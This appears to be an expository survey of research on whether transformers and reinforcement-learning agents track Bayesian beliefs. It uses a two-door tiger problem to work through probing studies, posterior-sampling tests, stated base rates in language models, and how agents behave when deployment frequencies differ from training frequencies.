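Work on whether transformers track beliefs grew largely from a 2024 paper by Adam Shai and others. They studied transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. Each sequence leads to a belief about the hidden state, and each belief is a point in a geometric space (a triangle when there are three hidden states). Shai and his co-authors found they could recover the arrangement of these points from the transformers' residual stream.

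Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this to two simple automata, each with a hidden state, that took each other's outputs as inputs. A transformer learned to predict the combined sequence of outputs. Linear probes recovered the correct belief about each automaton, accounting for at least 99.2% of the variation in the beliefs ($R^2 \geq 0.992$). Most of this belief structure appeared within the first few hundred steps of training.

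The transformer stored the beliefs about the two automata separately. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the two beliefs stay independent if they start out independent, so storing them separately saves space and loses no information. If one automaton has 3 possible states and the other has 6 combinations of state and next output, a joint belief needs 17 numbers, while two separate beliefs need 7 in total.

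They then patched in a belief about one automaton from a different sequence and left the transformer's belief about the other automaton unchanged. Patching scored about 98% on a scale where 0% means the patch had no effect and 100% means the transformer predicted from the new belief as accurately as it normally does from its own. A mixture of the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions, as one would expect if the transformer had learned a general rule linking beliefs to predictions. Patching did not work well for every pair of automata they tried, so researchers cannot always edit a belief that they can read.

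This is direct evidence that a transformer can use a belief. The match with exact Bayesian predictions also supports the claim about updating, at least for sequences like those in training. But the transformer only predicted what two interacting automata would do next. It did not choose actions or receive rewards.

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) probed a poker model for something closer to a value, the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs. The model was a transformer based on GPT-2, a small language model, and was trained to fill in missing tokens in records of over two million simulated hands. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. The cards determine the rank, so the nonlinear probe may have computed part of it from a representation of the cards.

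They also probed for equity, a player's estimated chance of winning with the opponents' cards hidden. Equity resembles the value of a belief state because it averages over the cards the opponents might hold. The nonlinear probe's estimates correlated with equity at 0.59, accounting for about 35% of its variation. The signal was strongest in the early layers. Equity also helped predict the records because the simulated players based their decisions partly on it. The study supports the claim that an observer can decode something like a value, but it includes no patching experiment to test whether the transformer used it.

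All these transformers learned to predict tokens rather than returns, which affects what they need to retain. In a version of the two-door case where the agent can listen only once, one sound moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.85 or 0.15. The agent should leave either way, so its value is 0 in both cases, and a network that estimates values doesn't need to retain the sound. A network trained to predict what a further sound would be does need to, because the chance of hearing "left" next is 74.5% after one "left" and 25.5% after one "right". But a predictor couldn't learn from the sounds alone that opening the wrong door loses 100 points. A good predictor may therefore keep parts of the belief that a critic would discard, and it may never calculate a value at all.

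Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, found a similar gap between representing a belief and acting well on it. They gave the agent the belief directly, as weighted guesses from a particle filter, and compared ways of compressing it before passing it to the policy and value networks. Across eight tasks, the compressed form that best preserved the belief was not necessarily the best for control. Training the compression to predict something relevant to the task often helped, but it hurt performance when it removed uncertainty that the agent needed to decide whether to gather information.

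Even a sensible summary of a belief can discard information the agent needs. A belief with one broad peak and a belief with two separate peaks may have the same mean and spread but require different actions. In this design, the networks receive no information about the hidden part of the state except the filter's belief, so the agent's choices depend on the hidden part only through that belief, which is not guaranteed for an agent that learns from raw histories.

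### Does in-context learning sample from a posterior?

Some transformers learn to act in new environments without any change to their weights, by choosing each action based on a record of past actions and rewards. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether such transformers choose actions as a Bayesian agent would.

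The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is trained on examples from many bandits. Each example pairs a record of plays with a label giving the best arm, or machine. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, DPT would output the posterior probability that each arm is best. Choosing arms with these probabilities is the same as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a possible set of payouts from its posterior and plays the arm that is best for that draw. DPT's action probabilities should therefore reveal its beliefs.

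Chen and colleagues derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet, and both have counterparts in the two-door case. One is that different records with the same relevant totals should lead to the same choices, just as "left, right" and "right, left" lead to the same belief. In a simple bandit, the relevant totals are how often the agent has played each arm and the total reward from each.

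The other condition is the martingale property, which requires the agent's expected future belief to equal its present belief, because an agent that expects its belief to rise on average should already have raised it. For example, the property holds when an agent at the two doors is about to listen.

Neither condition depends on a particular prior. A transformer that updated correctly from an unusual prior would still meet both, so an unusual prior can't explain a failure.

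Chen and colleagues tested the first condition by changing the records without changing the totals, drawing 5,000 environments for each test. One change sorted the plays by reward, from lowest to highest. The other replaced each arm's rewards with new ones that had the same average. They did this in three types of bandit, with records of up to 500 plays. DPT failed all 56 tests, and the largest p-value was about 0.0002.

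DPT predicts only actions, so it can't produce the imagined futures that the martingale test requires. Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. One predicts the best arm and its reward. It failed every martingale test, but this seems weak evidence, because even a perfectly trained version could fail. Suppose arm B pays out half the time, and arm A pays out either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. The present probability that A is best is 0.5. The variant has learned A's rewards only from cases in which A is best, so whenever it names A it predicts a payout with probability 0.9. A payout raises the probability that A is best to 0.9, and no payout lowers it to 0.1. Naming B changes nothing. The average probability afterwards is

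$$0.5\,(0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1) + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.66$$

instead of 0.5. The imagined futures are biased because the imagined choice of arm depends on which arm really is best. A demonstrator who can see the tiger creates the same problem for a critic trained on its choices.

The other variant doesn't have this flaw because it learned to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling, where the choice of arm depends only on earlier plays. It still failed 78 of 80 martingale tests, and the two it passed had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

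Chen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the plays caused the failures. They rebuilt DPT and the variant that predicts the best arm so that order could not affect either network. Sorting the plays therefore made no difference, but both networks still failed when the rewards were replaced.

These results are strong evidence against exact posterior sampling but give little indication of how large the errors are. With 5,000 pairs of records, an average difference of one percentage point would be unmistakable, even if individual differences typically varied by ten points. In one type of bandit, the variant trained on Thompson sampling earned about as much as Thompson sampling itself, although its action probabilities differed. Agents with similar rewards can therefore differ in their beliefs, and Mikulik and colleagues could have missed such differences because they compared bandit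 agents by their rewards.

Some of the altered records were also unlike anything in training. An arm's rewards normally had a standard deviation of 0.3, but the replacement noise had a standard deviation of nearly 0.6. A Bayesian agent that knew the true amount of noise would ignore the extra spread. A network that reacts to it violates the condition but might do better on ordinary records. The martingale test avoids this problem by letting the network produce its own continuations, though each test began from a single record.

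Both tests show that the transformers don't combine evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires. But the tests vary the history and not the frequency of different environments, so they don't show how the transformers would perform if, for instance, good arms became rarer than in training.

### Language models that read their own history

Large language models often act as agents by reading a growing transcript of their actions and observations. A 2024 study by Falck, Wang and Holmes found violations of the martingale property in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other language models of that generation. The study tested predictions on synthetic data, not an agent's choices.

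Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that language model agents generally fail to act on the belief alone. Two transcripts can support the same belief but differ in order, length or wording, and the model may act differently after each because its output depends on the text. They propose that a separate program should calculate the belief and give the model only that.

The argument shows that this failure is possible, but how often it happens depends on the model, since training could teach a model to treat equivalent transcripts alike. The natural test would be to give a model that reads the full transcript different histories that lead to equal beliefs, and compare its choices. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to include such an agent but left it out because of the cost.

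Three other agents all used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. One read only the latest observation, another kept a description of its belief in ordinary language, and the third received the exact probabilities from the separate program. In the tiger problem, the first two opened a door after a single sound in every episode. They found the safe door in 32 of 40 episodes, for an average return of −12. The agent with exact probabilities listened more and found the safe door in 38 of 40, for an average discounted return of about 3. This suggests that exact probabilities helped this model decide, but it doesn't show how the model would have acted if given a full transcript.

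To test consistency directly, they searched the recorded episodes for pairs of different histories with equal beliefs and measured how much the agent's choices differed between them. They found no usable pairs in the tiger problem and only 24 in a second task, an attack on a simulated computer network. The measure runs from 0 for identical choices to 0.693 for completely different ones. The median was 0 for the agent with exact probabilities and 0.043 for the agent with the written description.

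Random variation in the model's answers makes this difference hard to interpret. The agent with exact probabilities receives the same prompt whenever the belief is the same, so its true score should be 0 for every pair. Yet its upper quartile was 0.229, far above the other agent's median. Each estimate came from only five answers per history, so it could vary a lot by chance.

Other results from the attack task were no clearer. The agent with the written description had the highest average return, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. The claim that language models treat equivalent histories differently is therefore plausible but barely tested here. DPT's response to sorted records is better evidence that a transformer can treat such histories differently, although DPT is a small network trained only on bandits.

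### Finding the prior in a value estimate

Lambrechts and colleagues studied networks trained to estimate values, but measured what the networks' memories contained, not how accurate the estimates were. Another approach would be to calculate which probabilities the values imply.

The two-door case shows how this could work. Suppose a network estimates the value of every action, and the researcher knows the rewards and the accuracy of the sounds. Opening a door ends the case, so later mistakes can't affect the estimate. If $v$ is the network's estimate for opening the right-hand door, the implied probability that the tiger is on the left is

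$$q = \frac{v + 100}{110}$$

After two "left" sounds, an estimate of 6.678 implies a probability of 0.970 and therefore a prior of 0.5. An estimate of 5.0 implies a probability of 0.955. Dividing the odds by $(0.85/0.15)^2$, to undo the effect of the two sounds, gives a prior of about 0.40.

A single estimate always implies some prior, so it can't show that the network is Bayesian, but a second estimate can test this. If the network's prior is 0.40 and it updates correctly, it should estimate the value of opening the same door after only one "left" at about −13.4. An estimate of −6.5 would imply a prior of 0.5, and no single prior would fit both estimates. The network would then be misjudging the accuracy of the sounds, combining them incorrectly, or making some other error in its estimates.

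The same method can test whether values depend on the history only through the belief. "Left, right" and "right, left" both return the belief to the prior, so a given action should have the same estimated value after either sequence. If the estimates differ, the network is responding to something in the history that carries no information about the tiger.

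## When deployment frequencies differ from training frequencies

Suppose an agent trains on the two-door case with the tiger on the left in 90% of episodes. Its critic receives the full history and training is ideal, so the 90% acts as an exact prior. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) makes the same assumption about sequence models with frozen weights. The designer then deploys the agent where a coin toss decides which door hides the tiger, and the agent gets no information about the change.

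The trained agent listens once. If it hears "left", its probability for the left door rises from 0.9 to 0.981, so it opens the right door, which it values at 7.88. If it hears "right", the probability falls to 0.614. Neither door is then worth opening, and a second sound couldn't change that, so the agent leaves. It expects 5.15 from this plan.

The sounds are as reliable at deployment as they were in training. But after one "left" sound, the tiger is behind the right-hand door 15% of the time, up from 1.9% in training.

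| | Training (tiger on the left 90%) | Deployment (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first sound is "left" | 78% | 50% |
| Probability of the left door after it | 0.981 | 0.85 |
| Value of opening the right-hand door then | 7.88 | −6.5 |
| Value of the trained plan from the start | 5.15 | −4.25 |
| Value of listening twice and opening only if the sounds agree | 2.975 | 2.975 |

The agent would do better to leave at once for a payoff of 0, and better still to follow the two-listen plan, which is the best plan for an even prior.

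The trained value depends on both the sound and the training frequency. The same agent would have valued the right-hand door at −32.5 after a "right", and at −6.5 after a "left" if the training split had been even.

### Correcting the odds

If the designer knows both frequencies, the probabilities are easy to repair. In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a factor that depends only on the observations. That factor is the same in training and at deployment, so the designer can divide out the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones:

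$$\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(\text{left} \mid h)}{P_{\text{deploy}}(\text{right} \mid h)} = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(\text{left} \mid h)}{P_{\text{train}}(\text{right} \mid h)} \times \frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(\text{left})\,/\,P_{\text{deploy}}(\text{right})}{P_{\text{train}}(\text{left})\,/\,P_{\text{train}}(\text{right})}$$

After one "left", the trained odds are 51 to 1. The prior odds were 9 to 1 in training and are 1 to 1 at deployment, so the corrected odds are $51 \times 1/9 = 5.67$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85. With more than two states, the designer multiplies each state's trained probability by $P_{\text{deploy}}(s)/P_{\text{train}}(s)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

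A critic outputs values, though, and the probability behind a value can't always be recovered from it. It can be for opening a door, because the case ends there. A value of 7.88 implies a probability of 0.981, which the correction changes to 0.85, giving a corrected value of −6.5. But after "right" the trained agent leaves, so its situation is worth 0 whatever the probability is.

A critic that receives both the history and the tiger's location is easier to repair. Its value for each location remains correct for the old plan, because how often the tiger is on the left doesn't affect what happens once the location is given. The designer only has to average the two values with the corrected weights, which gives −6.5 after one "left".

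An agent that chooses each action by these re-averaged values still doesn't have a good plan. Before it has heard anything, listening has a value of −4.25, because the values are calculated as if the agent will open the door after a single "left". So it leaves at once and gets 0. The correction prevents the loss, but the agent needs a new plan to earn 2.975.

### When evidence outweighs the prior

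Each sound multiplies or divides the odds by 5.67, and $\ln 9/\ln 5.67 \approx 1.27$. So training with a 9 to 1 skew has the same effect on the agent's probabilities as about 1.3 extra sounds from the left. If the agent can go on listening, that head start soon stops mattering:

| Lead of one count over the other | Value of opening the door away from the sounds, even prior | Trained agent's value if "left" leads | Trained agent's value if "right" leads |
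|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.5 | 7.88 | −57.5 |
| 2 | 6.68 | 9.62 | −14.1 |
| 3 | 9.40 | 9.93 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 9.89 | 9.99 | 9.0 |

With a lead of four, the trained values are within a point of the correct ones. Each listen moves the count an average of 0.7 in the correct direction, so canceling the skew takes about 1.8 listens. With a penalty of one point per listen, the correction loses only about 1.8 points.

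The prior also affects how long the agent listens. The agent with the 90% prior opens a door after one "left", because its 0.981 belief that the tiger is on the left is high enough, so it never hears the second sound that might have stopped it. With a 99% prior, it wouldn't listen at all. It values immediately opening the right-hand door at 8.9, and one sound could not change its choice, since the door would still be worth 4.0 after a "right". Perfect knowledge of the tiger's location would add only 1.1 points, less than the penalty for two listens. At deployment, opening the right-hand door without listening is worth −45.

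It is reasonable to expect evidence to outweigh the prior if an agent keeps collecting evidence before it does anything it can't undo. But a strong prior tends to make an agent take irreversible actions without collecting more evidence first.

Evidence also can't raise a prior probability of zero. If the tiger was on the left in every training episode, an ideal learner stays certain that it is on the left however many sounds come from the right, and the odds correction would have to divide by zero. A real network has no such rule built in, and its response to an unfamiliar state depends on how it generalises.

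Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, found a clear case of this on a different kind of task. He trained LSTMs so that, with their weights then fixed, they could learn a new curve from a short run of examples. In one experiment, every training curve was a sum of three waves, with three, four and five cycles across the input range. The trained network quickly learned new curves made of these waves, but it didn't fit waves of other frequencies at all, however many examples it received. A Bayesian whose prior excluded those other frequencies would have done the same.

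Rabinowitz's other results fit the Bayesian picture less well. When the network had to learn linear maps, it increasingly fell short on maps that stretched their inputs more than 95% of the training maps did. Such maps were rare in training but not impossible, and the examples had so little noise that an exact Bayesian would have learned them almost perfectly. Rabinowitz suspects that the network's units saturate at a level set by training. In another version, all the training maps stretched their inputs by amounts within a fixed range. The network had no trouble with maps that stretched them by less than the minimum in that range, although a Bayesian with that prior would have ruled them out. The training distribution alone therefore doesn't determine where a network will fail.

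### Changed sounds and changed plans

The odds correction is meant for prior shift, in which hidden states become more or less common but observations depend on them as before. Other changes can look similar in the observations, but the correction doesn't fix them.

The microphone might be less accurate in deployment than in training. If an agent trained on an even split with a microphone that was right 85% of the time is deployed with one that is right 65% of the time, each sound should multiply the odds of the door it indicates by 1.86, but the agent still multiplies them by 5.67. After two "left"s, it assigns the left door a probability of 0.970 and values opening the right-hand door at 6.68. The correct figures are 0.775 and −14.7.

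A skewed prior multiplies the odds by the wrong factor once. If the agent overestimates the microphone's accuracy, the error is multiplied in again for each sound by which one side leads the other, so the odds are about 3 times too high with a lead of one sound, 9 times with a lead of two and 87 times with a lead of four. As long as the sounds are right more often than not, the agent would still end up favouring the correct door if it kept listening, but it will open a door much too early. If a wiring fault had swapped left and right, further listening would make it surer of the wrong door.

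It can be hard to tell which change has occurred. In training with the 90% skew, 78% of first sounds came from the left. If this falls to 50%, someone may now be placing the tiger by coin toss, or the microphone may be producing noise while the tiger is still usually on the left. Second sounds would distinguish these cases, because two sounds agree 74.5% of the time with a working microphone, wherever the tiger is, and half the time with pure noise. But the trained agent never listens twice, so its records contain no second sounds. It would have to rely on how often it finds the tiger behind the doors it opens, which would be 15% of the time with the coin toss and 10% with the noisy microphone, and it would lose 100 points each time.

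When the agent's input is the full history, a change of policy doesn't make its beliefs wrong, but it can still make its values wrong. Suppose the designer adds a rule at deployment that the agent may open a door only after two sounds that agree, and the tiger is still on the left 90% of the time. After one "left", the probability that the tiger is on the left is still 0.981, so correcting it would do harm. But the agent's situation is now worth 7.05 instead of 7.88, because the agent has to listen again, which reduces its reward, and leave if the two sounds disagree.

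### How badly a frozen agent can do

*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (Russo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that gather evidence, decide when to stop and then give an answer. One task is to find the spot with the most copper in a region using as few soil samples as possible. A critic decides when to stop by comparing the value of answering now with the value of another query. It learns both values under the training prior. The researchers then freeze the whole agent and ask what happens if task frequencies change.

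Their Lemma 15 rests on a simple observation. A frozen agent treats any given task exactly as it did before, so only the mix of tasks changes. Let $s(\theta)$ be its chance of success on task $\theta$. For a finite set of tasks, its success rate at deployment is

$$p' = \sum_\theta P_{\text{deploy}}(\theta)\, s(\theta) = \sum_\theta P_{\text{train}}(\theta)\, w(\theta)\, s(\theta), \qquad w(\theta) = \frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(\theta)}{P_{\text{train}}(\theta)}$$

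The second form requires that every deployment task could also occur in training. The same reweighting gives the average number of queries.

The plan's average return also depends on how often the tiger is on the left. The plan the agent learned from the 90% skew earns an average of 7.5 when the tiger is on the left and −16 when it is on the right. If the tiger is on the left with frequency $f$, the average return is $7.5f - 16(1-f)$, which is 5.15 at 90% and −4.25 at 50%. The plan loses points on average when the tiger is on the left less than about 68% of the time.

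Usually nobody knows $s(\theta)$ for every task. Proposition 9 gives bounds that need less information:

- If no task is more than $C$ times as common at deployment as in training, the failure rate is at most $C$ times what it was.
- The success rate can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two priors, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. This holds even for tasks that never occurred in training.
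- If the agent succeeds with probability at least $1-\eta$ on some set of tasks, its success rate is at least $1-\eta$ times the share of deployment tasks in that set.

Opening the tiger's door counts as failure. The tiger is on the right five times as often at deployment as in training, so $C = 5$, and failures rise from 1.5% of episodes to 7.5%. The first bound is exact here because the agent fails only when the tiger is on the right. The second bound is much looser. Because the distance is 0.4, this bound allows a rise of 40 percentage points, while the actual rise is 6.

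Proposition 10 also bounds the change in the average number of queries. The average can grow by at most a factor of $C$, and if there is a hard limit on queries, it can change by at most that limit times the total variation distance. In the two-door case the average doesn't change, because the trained agent listens once wherever the tiger is, so nobody would notice a problem by counting how many times it listens.

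These results measure the agent's performance, which can differ from its own estimates. The frozen critic still assigns a value of 5.15 to a plan that now loses 4.25 points on average.

Russo and colleagues trained agents on tasks spread evenly over a range, then tested them on uneven distributions. In a noisy search for a point in 20 dimensions, the target was 90% success. Agents that chose queries by sampling from their current guess about the answer stayed above 83% under every distribution. An agent with a separately trained actor reached 94% when the answers clustered in the middle, but only 61% when they clustered towards one edge. In another task, where every answer was about equally hard to find, success varied by less than four percentage points. A prior shift can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether it favours tasks the agent is bad at. The bound with $C$ gave no useful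 guarantee in the 61% case, because the ratio of test frequency to training frequency was unbounded near the edge.

### A note about the coin

Suppose each deployed episode now starts with a note giving the agent the fact it was missing, that a coin toss placed the tiger. A person who read the note would start from a probability of 0.5 and, after one "left", value opening the right-hand door at −6.5. Whether the agent does the same depends on how such notes were used in its training.

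Suppose that half of the training episodes began with a note that a coin flip decided the tiger's door and half with a note that the keeper chose it, and that the keeper chose the left door 90% of the time. The note is then an observation like any other. After one "left", the critic learns a value of −6.5 for episodes with the coin note and 7.88 for those with the keeper note. A critic that ignored the notes would predict 2.27 in both cases and make larger errors, so training favors using them.

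Suppose instead that the coin note appeared in a random half of the episodes, while the tiger was on the left 90% of the time in all of them. (A designer might have left the note in from an older version of the environment.) The average return is the same with or without the note, so the critic learns 7.88 either way. This agent has learned that the note carries no information, which was true in training.

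If the note never appeared in training, the network had no average return to learn for inputs that contain it. In a simple network, the note might switch on an input that was zero throughout training. The weights attached to that input got no training signal, so they may still hold their random starting values. The note could leave the value at 7.88, or raise or lower it by an amount unrelated to coins.

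So the same note can settle the agent's prior, do nothing, or disturb its values at random. Kiesewetter holds that evidence is available to an agent only if the agent has the capacity to take it into account. The agent that trained with informative notes has that capacity. It is much less clear that the other two do, even though all three receive the note.

Training can also determine how far an agent trusts its notes. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) trained small transformers on prediction tasks in which the input could include a description of the task, giving a best guess at the hidden rule. In some training sets the description was always about the right task, and in others it was about an unrelated one 1% or 10% of the time. Nothing in a description showed whether it was about the right task.

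Before seeing any examples, the ideal predictor scales the description's guess by the probability that the description is relevant. The networks instead scaled it by roughly the frequency of relevant descriptions in training. Those trained with 90% relevant descriptions used a weight of about 0.88 even when every test description was relevant. Nguyen and colleagues measure the harm by counting how many extra examples a description is worth to a predictor. For these networks, a description was worth 60% as many examples as it would have been for an ideal predictor.

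The opposite mistake, trusting descriptions too much, added little error. We can check why with the paper's formulas. If all descriptions are relevant, the lowest achievable squared error is 0.5, and a weight of 0.88 raises it to about 1.2. If a tenth are irrelevant, the lowest achievable error is already 9.9, and trusting every description fully adds only 0.5. This comparison depends on the squared-error loss, and too much trust could easily be the worse mistake when there is a tiger behind one of the doors.

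### Stated base rates in language models

A large language model has an advantage over the agent that never saw a note, because its training text contains many mentions of coins and percentages that help predict the text that follows. Does it use a base rate stated in the prompt when that rate differs from the one it learned in training?

Small open models from 2024 mostly do not adjust their probabilities to match a frequency stated in the prompt. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. When the researchers stated the coin's bias in the prompt, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or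 100%. Listing past flips in the prompt changed the models' probabilities much more than stating the bias did. Three flips made a significant difference, although even a hundred did not remove the error. Within one family of models, those with up to 12 billion parameters used the stated bias no better than much smaller ones.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues conclude that the models' updating was broadly sound and that most of the error came from poor priors. The models were therefore in a position much like that of the agent at the two doors. Their updating was not exactly Bayesian, since a model that gave older flips less weight fitted the predictions better.

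More recent models can do much better if they reason before answering. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, each prompt listed a few numbers scattered around a hidden mean, gave the distribution the mean came from, and asked for the next number. In the most informative version, knowing the distribution was worth as much as seeing 36 extra numbers. Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the benefit that an ideal predictor would. With reasoning, four of six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had errors very close to the ideal predictor's.

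The number in the sentence was close to the answer, so a model could have done well just by copying it. The researchers therefore also gave the models the same sentences with the precision understated. An ideal predictor that believed the sentence would rely on it less, and its benefit from the sentence would fall from 34.6 extra numbers to 13.7. The benefit fell to between 11 and 14 for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, so these models were using the stated precision.

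The prompt could also warn that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong. An ideal predictor then gets a benefit of 5.0 extra numbers, nearly all of it from checking the sentence against the listed numbers. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched this with reasoning but got only about 1 without it.

This is good evidence that some models can combine a stated prior with observations. It is weaker evidence that they would favor a stated prior over a trained one when the two conflict, because training gives a model little reason to expect one hidden mean over another. The coin experiment does include such a conflict, but it tested only older and smaller models, which answered without reasoning.

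Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested a stronger trained expectation, but their experiment leaves the question open for another reason. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one of two hospital workers, a man and a woman, was a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then revised their estimate after learning that the man (or the woman) had recently performed surgery. Their answers came close to what Bayes' rule gives for their own estimates. But the prompt stated no base rate, and in at least 99% of trials the models also said that nurses *never* perform surgery. If that is true, the surgery identifies the doctor whatever the base rate, so the answers provide very little evidence about how the models weigh base rates.

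### Testing which distribution the values follow

Most evaluations of trained agents can't show whether an agent follows its training frequencies or the true ones, because they draw the test tasks from the training distribution. In *VariBAD*, for example, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to explore unfamiliar environments, and in a small grid world it came close to the Bayes-optimal strategy for the distribution of goals it was trained on. An agent that followed its training frequencies and one that followed the true frequencies would have behaved alike in this test.

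A better test would pull the two apart. Train three copies of an agent on the two-door case, with the tiger on the left in 10%, 50% and 90% of episodes, and include notes of whatever kind the test is about. Freeze them. Then give all three the coin note and one "left", and read off the value of opening the right-hand door:

| Tiger on the left in training | Value if it follows the training frequency | Value if it follows the note |
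|---|---|---|
| 10% | −57.5 | −6.5 |
| 50% | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| 90% | 7.88 | −6.5 |

The agents should take some random actions in training. Otherwise the agent with the 10% prior would hardly ever open the right-hand door after "left", and its estimate of the value of doing so would be a guess.

Real agents will probably fall somewhere between the two columns. To measure where, convert each value into the probability $q$ that it implies for the left door, repeat the test with different notes and different numbers of sounds, and fit

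$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha \ln(\text{training odds}) + \beta \ln(\text{stated odds}) + \kappa\, n \ln 5.67$$

where $n$ is the number of "left"s minus the number of "right"s. An agent that ignores the notes has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. One that follows them has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. In both cases $\kappa$ should be 1, and any other value means that the agent misjudges the sounds. Suppose the agent with the 90% prior reads the coin note, hears "left" and values the door at 3.0. This implies a probability of 0.936 and, if $\kappa = 1$, odds of 2.6 to 1 before the sound. The training skew has then kept about 43% of its weight ($\alpha \approx 0.43$).

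Some of the notes should be false, so that following the note is not always right. The tester should also change how often the tiger is actually on the left. If the agent's memory is wiped after every episode, this can't change its value for a given note and sound unless something else in the input reveals the frequency. An agent that keeps its memory across episodes could learn the new frequency from experience, and its values should then gradually shift to reflect it.

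If no critic is left to examine, the agent's choices can be used in place of its values. With no listens left, an agent should open the right-hand door instead of leaving as long as the penalty for finding the tiger is less than ten times the odds that the tiger is behind the left door. After one "left", an agent that follows the 90% frequency would accept a penalty of up to 510 points, while one that follows the coin note would accept up to about 57. This test works only if the penalty varied in training and the agent could observe it. Otherwise, the penalty is another note whose meaning the agent never learned in training.

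A researcher can also look for the prior inside the network. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares language models that learned to recommend flights from an ideal Bayesian model's outputs with others that learned from the correct answers. Those trained on the Bayesian outputs did better, and exchanging the models' internal beliefs transferred part of the advantage. A researcher could try the same exchange between the agents with the 90% and 50% priors, after both have heard one "left". If the 50% agent's value moves from −6.5 towards 7.88, the training frequency is at least partly stored in the belief. If it doesn't move, the memory may hold only a record of the sounds, and the network may apply the prior later, when it turns that record into a value.

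## Uncertainty about deployment as part of the evidence

A critic that trains on a finite set of situations learns values that are correct on average for that set. The set is also evidence, which can be weak, about what the agent will meet later. Suppose a designer watches the keeper for ten nights and sees him put the tiger behind the left door on nine of them. The designer then trains an agent on simulated episodes that replay those ten nights. With the full history as input, the critic's prior for the left door becomes 0.9, whether training lasts a thousand episodes or a billion. Yet a keeper who chooses the left door only 70% of the time would choose it on exactly nine of ten nights about one time in eight.

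If every frequency was equally likely before the ten nights, the probability for the left door on the next night is 10/12, or 0.833. This slightly different prior changes the best plan. After hearing "left" once, the trained agent opens the right-hand door, which it values at 7.88. An agent that starts from 0.833 and also hears "left" once values opening that door at 6.25 and listening again at 6.70, so it should listen again.

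### The epistemic POMDP

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) treats what the agent hasn't learned from its training data as a hidden state. In the problems it studies, each episode has a context that stays fixed, such as the layout of a maze, and the agent trains on only some of the contexts. At test time the agent may fully observe a new maze and still be unsure which moves lead to the exit.

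Let $M$ be a full description of how the environment behaves in every context. The designer starts with a prior $P(M)$ over such descriptions, and the training data $D$ turns it into a posterior $P(M \mid D)$. Together they define a new decision problem, the epistemic POMDP:

1. Each episode begins with a random draw of one environment $M$ from the posterior.
2. The agent acts in $M$ until the episode ends.
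3. The agent observes the state of $M$, but never which environment it is in.

In the ten-night example, each $M$ is a possible keeper with his own frequency. The agent's belief now covers the keeper as well as the tiger, and its evidence includes the training data as well as the sounds it has heard.

Write $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. Proposition 5.1 states that the policy's return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time:

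$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\big[J_M(\pi) \mid D\big]$$

If the prior is well specified, meaning that the true environment is drawn from $P(M)$, then the true environment has the distribution $P(M \mid D)$ given the training data. The epistemic POMDP draws its environments from the same distribution, so a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP and its expected return at test time are the same average of $J_M(\pi)$. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected return at test time, although it may do badly in the environment the agent actually gets.

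The best policy may also choose actions that are wrong in every possible environment. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with two equally likely environments. One action earns 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another earns the reverse, and staying put earns 0 in both. An agent without memory should stay put, for the same reason that the rescuer in the miners case should block neither shaft. An agent that remembers its rewards could do better over a long episode, because trying one of the first two actions once would earn −0.5 on average but reveal which environment it is in.

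### The zookeeper and the guessing game

An agent can be optimal in training and still have a poor plan for new cases. In an example from the same paper, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to use the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if that happens more than 5% of the time, peeking is better.

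The map always shows where the otters are, so the robot is uncertain only about how to read it. A critic trained on the old zoos values map-reading as if it were certain to succeed, because map-reading never failed in its training episodes.

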